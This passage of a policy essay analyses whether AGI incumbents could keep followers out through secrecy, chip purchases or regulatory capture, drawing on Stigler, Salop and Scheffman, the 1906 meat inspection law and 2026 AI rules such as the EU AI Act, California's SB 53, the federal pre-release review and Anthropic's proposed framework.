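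The table also shows what happens if the follower's pace changes. The last column gives the follower's delay in reaching the level the leader has after one year at its new pace.

| Follower's pace, in points a year | Gap after one year | Time to reach the leader's original level | Delay in reaching the leader's level after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, because secrecy slows it down | 28 points | 12 months | 48 months |
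| 14 throughout | 21 points | 6 months | 18 months |
| 14, then 28 after it reaches the leader's original level | 14 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 21, because it benefits from the leader's research | 14 points | 4 months | 8 months |

The last column matters if the leader speeds up before it has AGI, as METR's findings suggest Anthropic has. If AGI arrived a year after the leader's pace doubled, a follower that stayed at 14 points a year would need another 18 months to match it, rather than six.

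But a follower would probably not stay at 14 points a year. Once it had a model as good as the one that doubled the leader's pace, it could use that model for its own research and would then repeat the leader's progress six months later. The gap would settle at 14 points, twice the original, but the delay would still be six months. If the leader's pace kept doubling, the gap would grow without limit, but a follower that repeated every step would stay six months behind.

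It could do this only if it had enough chips and could work out the same methods. A rival incumbent probably could, but a small newcomer might resemble the slowest follower in the table. Even that follower reaches the leader's original level within a year, though the index doesn't measure everything that might make an AGI dangerous.

The leader might also choose to move more slowly than it could. The Indian Express reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. At the original pace, a leader that stopped for six months while the follower kept working would lose its entire 7-point lead.

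### Keeping the benefit from followers

An owner could weaken the slipstream effect by refusing to sell AI research work. Selling nothing at all would weaken it most reliably, but the owner would lose the income that pays for its chips. Anthropic's revenue, for example, now covers nearly all its operating expenses. Without customers, it would have to rely on investors or make money by using the AGI itself.

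Banning only AI research would cost less but would be hard to enforce. Much of that research is writing and testing software, so a filter strict enough to stop it would block ordinary programmers too. A determined customer could also split a project into small tasks that looked harmless.

The owner could instead sell older models and keep the best one for itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic did this in 2026 when it reserved a model it called Model 2 for internal use. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, and thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately didn't give it many general skills. Anthropic may therefore have lost few sales by withholding it. An AGI would be much more valuable to customers, so withholding it would cost the owner much more.

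Keeping methods secret is cheaper, and it would delay followers that rely on published work. The main drawback is a loss of trust. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's conclusions harder for others to check, and thezvi wants Congress to demand the full assessment. OpenAI published its text-prediction figures even though this helped competitors, because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

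Secrecy also becomes less effective as other developers get better AI systems that do research, because those systems can rediscover what the first developer is hiding. METR has publicly concluded that using AI heavily in research has probably come close to doubling one company's pace, so part of the secret is already available to every developer.

Buying up chips would be the most expensive option. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 52,000 H100s, only about 0.3% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to control nearly every AI chip in the world, including those of competitors and foreign states. Buying fewer would raise prices, but while better algorithms and chips keep cutting costs 8.5-fold a year, even a doubling of chip rents would delay a newcomer by only about four months. The owner would also pay the higher prices, for chips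 that lose value every year. Large purchases would do more to keep followers from the frontier than to prevent a 10^26 FLOP run, especially if compute for experiments is what limits research.

Rival incumbents could sustain some of these measures without an agreement. Every developer benefits from keeping its own methods secret, whatever the others do, so secrecy is likely to last. Competition for chips raises prices for newcomers even if no incumbent is trying to exclude them. But to keep refusing to sell AI research work, the incumbents would need an agreement that they could enforce against one another, because each would earn more by selling while the others refused. A rival six months behind could soon offer a system as good as the first AGI to the customers the leader had turned away, and a single developer that published its weights would make everyone else's refusal pointless. Competition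 law might forbid such an agreement unless a government required it.

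## What is regulatory capture, and when does it keep newcomers out?

If competition law stops incumbents from agreeing to shut newcomers out, they could try to get a government to do it for them. Regulatory capture can have two nearly opposite results, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Incumbents might obtain strict rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep new competitors out, which is what most commentators on AI mean by the term. They might also get rules weakened or prevent them altogether, which makes it easier for anyone to build AGI, including careless developers.

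A rule that kept out dangerous newcomers might not count as capture, because the public would benefit too. The argument against a pivotal act depends on incumbents wanting such a rule for their own profit and having enough influence to get it, whether or not that counts as capture.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The theory dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it mainly benefits them. The article is now the standard reference on capture, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

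Stigler argues that an industry can use the government's power to compel people, which companies lack, in four ways: to get money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, and fix prices. A subsidy is less attractive than it looks because it draws new firms into the industry, and they take a share of the money. Stigler says this is why American oil refiners had import quotas instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery.

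He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, more than 5,000 applicants a year asked for a federal certificate, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

Stigler also saw limits to regulatory capture. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation often favours them. The smallest refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. He also noted that entry is very hard to police in some trades, such as domestic service, because anyone can hire a servant.

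The theory is weaker at explaining how regulation begins. Industries have opposed new rules so often that it is implausible they generally ask for regulation, according to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021). An industry that fails to block a rule may still reshape it later.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a company can gain from a rule that also costs it money. In their model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones and earns:

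profit = *p* × *x* − *C*(*x*, *a*), where *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*)

Here *p* is the price, *x* is the dominant firm's output and *C* is its cost. *D* is total demand and *S* is the small firms' supply. The strategy *a* could be lobbying for a mandatory product standard. If the standard raises the small firms' costs, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. For example, if the standard adds $1 per unit to the dominant firm's costs and $5 to the small firms', and the price rises by $3, the dominant firm earns $2 more on every unit.

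Raising competitors' costs is easier than driving them out by selling at a loss, because the dominant firm profits immediately, even if the competitors survive. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory standard could exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) describes how a law that protects businesses from competition can pass when another group supplies a public reason for it. Few politicians would vote for a law whose only purpose was to protect a large company. Yandle's example is laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them because they disapprove of drinking, which gives politicians a public reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because bars can't compete with them that day. Regulators also like a simple rule that applies to everyone, because it is easy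 to enforce and gives them fewer chances to make a mistake.

With AGI, people who fear a catastrophe could be the Baptists and incumbents the bootleggers. Both groups would want to keep newcomers out, but they would disagree if the safety advocates also wanted to restrict the incumbents.

### How companies influence the rules

Companies gain influence over regulation because they follow the details of rules while the public does not. A company may gain or lose billions from a rule that matters only slightly to each member of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI.

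Wei and colleagues studied how this influence works in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 13 of the interviews, experts identified direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, as important. Industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said that politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

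Lawmakers then need facts, and the companies have most of them. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose. This problem came up in nine interviews. One example was that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also influence which problems lawmakers think about. This was the most common concern, raised in 15 interviews. For instance, a developer might persuade lawmakers that the danger lies in how customers use a model, so that the rules apply to the customers.

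People also move between government and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. Companies hire former officials for their contacts and their knowledge of the rules, and officials who hope for such a job have a reason not to offend a future employer. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied to exempt it from parts of the European Union's AI Act. Mistral was a small company founded in 2023, so in this case the revolving door helped a newcomer avoid a burden. Interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered at the time, but several expected it to matter more once governments had AI rules to enforce.

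Finally, the companies may help write the rules. Many laws leave the technical detail to standards bodies, where large firms can afford to send experts to every meeting. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped draft, became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional.

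### Compliance costs and licences

A rule can keep newcomers out by costing too much to obey. Suppose every AI company, whatever its size, must spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork and earns a profit of 10% on its sales before this cost.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the rule | $500 million | $2 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
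| Profit or loss after the rule | $495 million profit | $3 million loss |

The large company loses 1% of its profit, while the small one has to raise its prices or close. If ten such small companies closed and the large one took over all their sales at the same margin, it would gain $20 million in profit, four times the $5 million it spends on compliance. If only two closed, it would gain $4 million, which wouldn't cover its compliance costs. An incumbent therefore benefits from a burdensome rule only if the rule removes enough competition to make up for the cost of complying.

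Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt mainly with costs that grow with output, rather than fixed costs. A fixed cost matters most to a company deciding whether to enter a market, because the company has to pay it before selling anything.

Even a large compliance bill would be small compared with a frontier developer's other costs. The table compares a hypothetical $50 million bill with three of the costs estimated earlier.

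| What the newcomer is paying for | Cost | Compliance bill compared with that cost |
|---|---|---|
| A research programme as large as OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute | $5 billion | 1% |
| One training run of 10^26 FLOP | $225 million | 22% |
| A run that matches it two and a half years later | $1 million | 50 times as much |

A newcomer that can raise $5 billion can raise another $50 million. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed, a think-tank economist, similarly said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry does not apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

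That argument is weaker for a comparable system, because the cost of training one keeps falling and the cost of compliance may not. A group with $100 million could match a $1 billion AGI after about 13 months, or about 17 months if it had to set aside $50 million for compliance. But a group with less than $50 million could never build the system legally, however cheap training became. A fixed compliance cost could therefore exclude small groups for longer than the price of computing would, unless AI made compliance cheaper too. It would not stop criminal organisations or other groups that ignored the law.

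A licence that the government can refuse is a much stronger barrier. Money doesn't guarantee approval, so the government can turn away a technology giant as easily as a start-up. The licence may also deter companies from applying, because few investors would put billions into a project that an official could block. Stigler considered such licences far more effective than anything companies could do on their own to keep competitors out. But a company that already has a licence can usually keep growing. American trucking firms could add as many trucks as they liked under a single certificate, and a licensed AI developer might likewise be free to build any number of dangerous systems.

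Some rich newcomers could get around a licence requirement by buying a company that already had a licence. Whether the requirement blocked anyone else would depend on the grounds for refusal. If the agency had to approve every applicant that passed a published safety test, the licence would be another compliance cost. If the agency could refuse applicants because it thought the country had enough developers, as airline regulators in effect did, even a careful newcomer might never get a licence.

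### Meat inspection in the United States

American meat inspection shows how the two barriers can work together. In the late nineteenth century, a few large Chicago packers, whom critics called the Beef Trust, supplied much of the country's meat. Newman (2024) argues in *Playing the Defense* that the packers turned a law aimed at them to their advantage.

In February 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge then proposed compulsory federal inspection, paid for by the packers. The large packers opposed his bill, and two of their executives worked with allies in the House of Representatives on a version funded by taxpayers. One of the executives, Thomas Wilson, told Congress that the packers had no objection to as many inspectors as the government wanted, as long as they didn't have to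 pay. He also complained that smaller firms had an unfair advantage because they escaped inspection. In June, Congress passed a law that gave the large packers most of what they wanted.

According to Newman, the law hurt small packers in three ways. They had to rebuild their plants to meet sanitary standards that the large packers' modern plants mostly met already. They lost money when inspectors condemned diseased animals, a loss the large packers had borne since the 1890s. And if the Department of Agriculture decided that a plant was too small to justify an inspector, the plant had to stop selling meat across state lines. The first two were compliance costs, while inspection worked like a licence that the government could refuse.

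The number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Over the same period, the profits of Armour, a large packer, rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9%. The large packers' share of federally inspected animals grew from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. It fell to 58% by 1929, after a depression and the arrival of refrigerated trucks, which let smaller plants compete.

These figures don't prove that the law caused the whole decline. Some packers may have kept selling within their own states, and others might have failed anyway. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, acknowledges that other historians see the 1906 law as a genuine attempt to protect the public, and that federal regulation made meat better. Weaker firms had wanted regulation too. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) attributes an earlier inspection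 law, passed in 1891, partly to small slaughterhouses' and farmers' fear of the Chicago packers.

Even if Newman is right, the barrier still left 300 interstate packers, enough for a competitive market. If 300 companies could build AGI, Yudkowsky would expect at least one of them to be careless.

### What studies of AI companies find

Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared rule-weakening capture, in which companies prevent regulation, dilute it, or win exemptions from it. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One was the economist who thought entry barriers were irrelevant to projects this expensive. Another said that AI companies were not yet trying to protect themselves through regulation because they had not succeeded commercially. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic, which now earns billions in revenue each quarter.

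One former congressional staffer said that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they could raise rivals' costs while changing little themselves. Some interviewees thought that companies could sincerely support safety rules, but Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the governments discussed was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI.

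Birhane and colleagues compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, ignoring existing laws and funding research, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Researchers in their group had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 came from Reuters and appeared around four events they considered critical: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article independently and then settled their disagreements. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common, so the categories evidently leave a lot to judgement.

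They found 249 instances. The most common involved influencing public debate, followed by evading or stretching laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The most frequent accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and would harm the national interest. These are all arguments for fewer rules, whereas a company that wanted a licensing system would more likely say that AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build.

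This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the 27 mechanisms is specifically about licences or barriers to entry. The closest are using a dominant position to set standards and putting economic pressure on competitors. Birhane and colleagues also recorded tactics rather than results, and did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Still, a company could use the same lobbyists to get a licensing law passed.

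Research on other industries supports the same conclusion, however. David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, who edited a 2013 book on capture, call pressure to reduce regulation "corrosive capture" and think it is probably now much more common than pressure to expand regulation. They note that agencies devoted to a single industry, like the airline board Stigler described, have become much rarer. Health, safety and environmental agencies oversee many industries at once, so a company usually has more to gain from lighter rules than from trying to turn the agency against its competitors.

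### When incumbents would want to block entry

An AI incumbent has good reasons to prefer weak rules while its main competitors are other incumbents. A licence they all hold gives none of them an advantage over the others, and its conditions could slow them down. Frontier developers would also bear most of the burden of rules aimed at the most capable systems. If high costs already keep newcomers out, an incumbent gains little by lobbying for another barrier.

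Other parts of the industry would probably oppose a barrier to newcomers too. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell to newcomers, and venture capital firms own shares in them. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, since the accusation can be a way to fight regulation. If incumbents asked for a licensing system, their opponents would have the money to fight it and could argue that it was regulatory capture.

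The incumbents' preference could change if lawmakers were going to regulate anyway, as the Chicago packers found in 1906. They might accept strict rules in exchange for terms that suited them. Their preference could also change if newcomers began to take their customers. Businesses already use cheap open-weight models in place of the leaders' products. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will value control over entry most when new firms can start easily, and the falling cost of a comparable system makes starting easier every year.

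But falling costs also make a barrier harder to enforce, until policing AI developers might be as hard as policing who hires domestic servants. By the time incumbents most wanted a barrier, it would be at its least effective. To get an effective one, they would have to lobby early, while high costs still protected them and weak rules still looked more profitable.

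## Do current and proposed AI rules shut newcomers out?

By December 2026, the European Union, two American states and the White House had adopted rules or procedures for frontier AI. None requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Most require large developers to test their models, publish the results and report accidents. A newcomer could meet these requirements, if they applied to it at all. Proposals for new American laws range from similar duties to an outright ban.

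### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act is the broadest. Since August 2025 it has applied to any developer, wherever it is based, that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) in the EU. Developers must document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must also notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

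These heavier duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue, so a start-up that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would have the same duties as OpenAI. But complying would probably cost little compared with the $225 million training run, and the start-up would not need anyone's approval to begin. The Act also mainly covers models that developers put on the market. It exempts military systems and pre-release research, so a group that built an AGI purely for its own use, or a state that built one for its army, might have no duties under it.

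California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must all publish basic information about each new model of that size and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than half a percent of the price of a 10^26 FLOP run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

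California's law may already not cover many of the most advanced models. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which puts them outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Congress could also override the states. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

### Federal review before release

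The US government's informal testing of AI models comes closer to a licensing system than any of these laws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, by May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the office had no permanent legal standing.

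President Trump added a second procedure on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

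Events that summer made the review look less voluntary. Amazon reported a way around a Claude model's safeguards, and the government eventually responded with export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model widely only after negotiating with officials. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* concludes that AI companies now need to keep the government happy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

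Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner wrote. The White House showed it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else guessing at the rules.

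That objection has some force. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify for review. The law firm also expects that companies which stay out could face informal pressure once their competitors take part. A newcomer without contacts in Washington would find all this harder than OpenAI did. The trusted-partner system could also slow followers, since partners can use the best models before anyone else, including for AI research.

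The review has large gaps, though, as a way of keeping AGI from spreading. It begins when a developer prepares to release a model, so it does not affect a group that trains a model and does not release it. It also appears to leave out open-source models, according to three people interviewed by Axios and cited in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If they are right, a newcomer can avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the kind of release that helps other newcomers most.

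The company that has suffered most from federal power so far is Anthropic, an incumbent that the Pentagon labelled a supply chain risk. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, later warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with. An informal licence gives officials wide discretion, and they may use it in ways incumbents would not like.

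### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, it calls on frontier developers to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
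2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. By early December the companies had promised to appoint their internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said the board committees should meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)).

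A newcomer can ignore the accord for now. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of Congress turning it into law, which could change that. The accord could also affect newcomers without becoming law, because voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct even for companies that never signed them, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes. A court might then judge a start-up negligent for having no outside auditor.

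The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those standards later became compulsory, the incumbents would have written the rules for their future competitors. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Its effect on newcomers would depend on who wrote the standards and whether they were compulsory.

### What Anthropic has proposed

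In its Advanced AI Framework, released in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed binding rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its best models.

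The framework offers several ways to block a dangerous model. An agency might bar a developer from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or might have to ask a court to do so. In extreme cases, the government could restrict models already in use. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei compares this to the inspections aircraft must pass before entering service. These powers cover deployment, and the framework does not propose a licence for training models.

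Anthropic also suggests limits that would make it hard to use the agency against competitors. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. An official could not reject a careful newcomer on the grounds that the country already had enough developers.

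A less prominent part of the framework would make it harder for followers to catch up. Large developers would have to guard their weights and algorithmic secrets against theft, and they would get official channels to warn the government and one another about attempts to distil their models. These measures would raise followers' costs without regulating the followers themselves. They also have a plausible safety purpose, since stolen weights could immediately give a careless group a dangerous system.

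Anthropic later turned some of these ideas into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, and a version reached the press in the autumn. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended it in a statement that thezvi quotes and criticises. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment. The court could stop the developer from using the model internally as well as from releasing it. The bill would also override some state laws.

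thezvi objects that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He also thinks the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic took from California law, is too narrow, since it requires around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the thresholds should probably be reconsidered and promised to revise the language on state laws. A high burden of proof would protect a careless newcomer as much as it protected Anthropic.

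On 30 November, Amodei went further, setting out five principles for legislation. The measures Common Dreams lists include risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, government power to block models that fail independent tests, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and they might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

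Rules that apply before training could exclude newcomers in a way the June framework could not, because a regulator might find that a newcomer had not met the safety threshold and stop it before it had built anything dangerous. But if the new rules kept the June framework's size test, most newcomers would not have to submit an assessment.

The waiting period would mainly restrain the leaders. In the earlier example, the leader was 7 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and both developers gained 14 points a year. If a 90-day wait stopped the leader's progress entirely while the follower kept working, the lead would shrink by about 3.5 points, or half. The actual reduction would be smaller because the leader could continue its research with older models.

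### The charge that incumbents want to restrain competitors

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Critics saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and said the state laws it encouraged were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements.

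We can test whether the rules shut newcomers out by applying them to three hypothetical cases. The first is a large technology company that enters the field late and spends $5 billion a year on AI research. The second is a start-up with $300 million and no revenue. Each trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and offers it in Europe and California. The third is a small group that trains an equally capable model two years later. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute required sixfold each year, the group needs only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $3 million.

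| Rule | Large technology company | Start-up | Small group two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Not covered unless the Commission designates its model |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Amodei is therefore largely right about small firms. SB 53 requires little of the start-up, and Anthropic's framework requires nothing. But if the exemptions work as Anthropic describes, they also leave newcomers free to build a comparable system, which weakens any hope that captured regulation will stop AGI from spreading. The company with $5 billion would have to comply, but it could easily pay for the tests and reports.

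We can't infer what incumbents want from the exemptions alone, since these companies could ask for stricter rules once newcomers threatened their profits. A revenue threshold also stops protecting a start-up once it begins to take customers from them. Still, recent evidence suggests that incumbents are more interested in weakening rules than in using them to exclude rivals. Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director at the nonprofit LawAI, told Anthropic on 30 November that it had to be judged by its actions. He said that the only federal bill it had supported was its own draft, which lacked the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong safety laws despite what its staff write.

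Other critics use the term "regulatory capture" to mean government approval of dangerous AI development rather than a barrier to entry. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that under Amodei's plan companies would keep developing AI dangerously with the government's approval, which a newcomer could also get.

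Meta planned to spend $65 million on the 2026 elections, which thezvi describes as anti-regulation spending, but later withdrew $25 million. Incumbents that disagree about whether to have rules would find it hard to lobby together for a licensing system.

### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It had not become law by early December. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had comprehensive regulations in place.

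Unlike the company proposals, the bill would stop incumbents as well as newcomers, so it is not a barrier to entry in the usual sense. It would not depend on the incumbents' self-interest to keep newcomers out. But incumbents have little reason to lobby for a law that closes their most valuable projects. The ban therefore has supporters with moral reasons, whom Yandle calls "Baptists", but no "bootleggers", his term for supporters who would profit from it.

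That could change if one company already had an AGI when a pause took effect, and the law let it keep selling the system while forbidding anyone to develop another. The pause would protect the incumbent better than any licence. How long it lasted would depend on the regulations that replaced it. The permanent ban might not cover such an AGI, because a system that works as well as skilled people does not necessarily surpass them. Whether a comparable system was illegal would depend on the bill's definitions.

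A court order can also stop a project, but it applies only to the company involved. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If the states won, OpenAI's competitors, including newcomers, would gain time to catch up.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these rules use training compute to decide which developers to cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should base coverage on the company instead. Their sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties could cover all of the company's risky activities, including how it guards algorithmic secrets or screens new staff, rather than only the properties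 of a particular model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons to distrust compute thresholds. No research shows that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, which lawmakers chose as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. OpenAI then released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before it answered, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly used less compute than the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

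Compute is also hard to count. The law would have to specify whether compute counts when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, and how to treat failed runs that the developer restarts. The hardest case is when a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the second model. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever interpretation kept them under the threshold.

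Spending is easier for legislators to follow, and it changes more slowly than technology. A company could try to split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. But courts already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

A high spending threshold would deliberately spare small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count this as an advantage because it leaves start-ups free to experiment and reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. It also means that their law could not be a barrier to newcomers. Suppose the first AGI came from a programme that cost $5 billion. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and chips got cheaper at the usual rate, a newcomer could build a comparable system for less than $1 billion after about nine months, and the law would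 not apply to it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the risk that would remain. They think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close cooperation between countries. They put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

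### A threshold that has to keep falling

Suppose a dangerous ability needs *C* FLOP of training compute today, the law covers models above *L* FLOP, and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. The law stops covering new models with that ability after *t* years:

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*)

If the ability needs 10^26 FLOP today, a threshold at that level, like California's, stops covering it almost immediately. The table shows how long two lower thresholds would keep covering it, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the EU and Anthropic use.

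| Yearly algorithmic progress | Years until the ability needs only 10^25 FLOP | Years until it needs only 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 |

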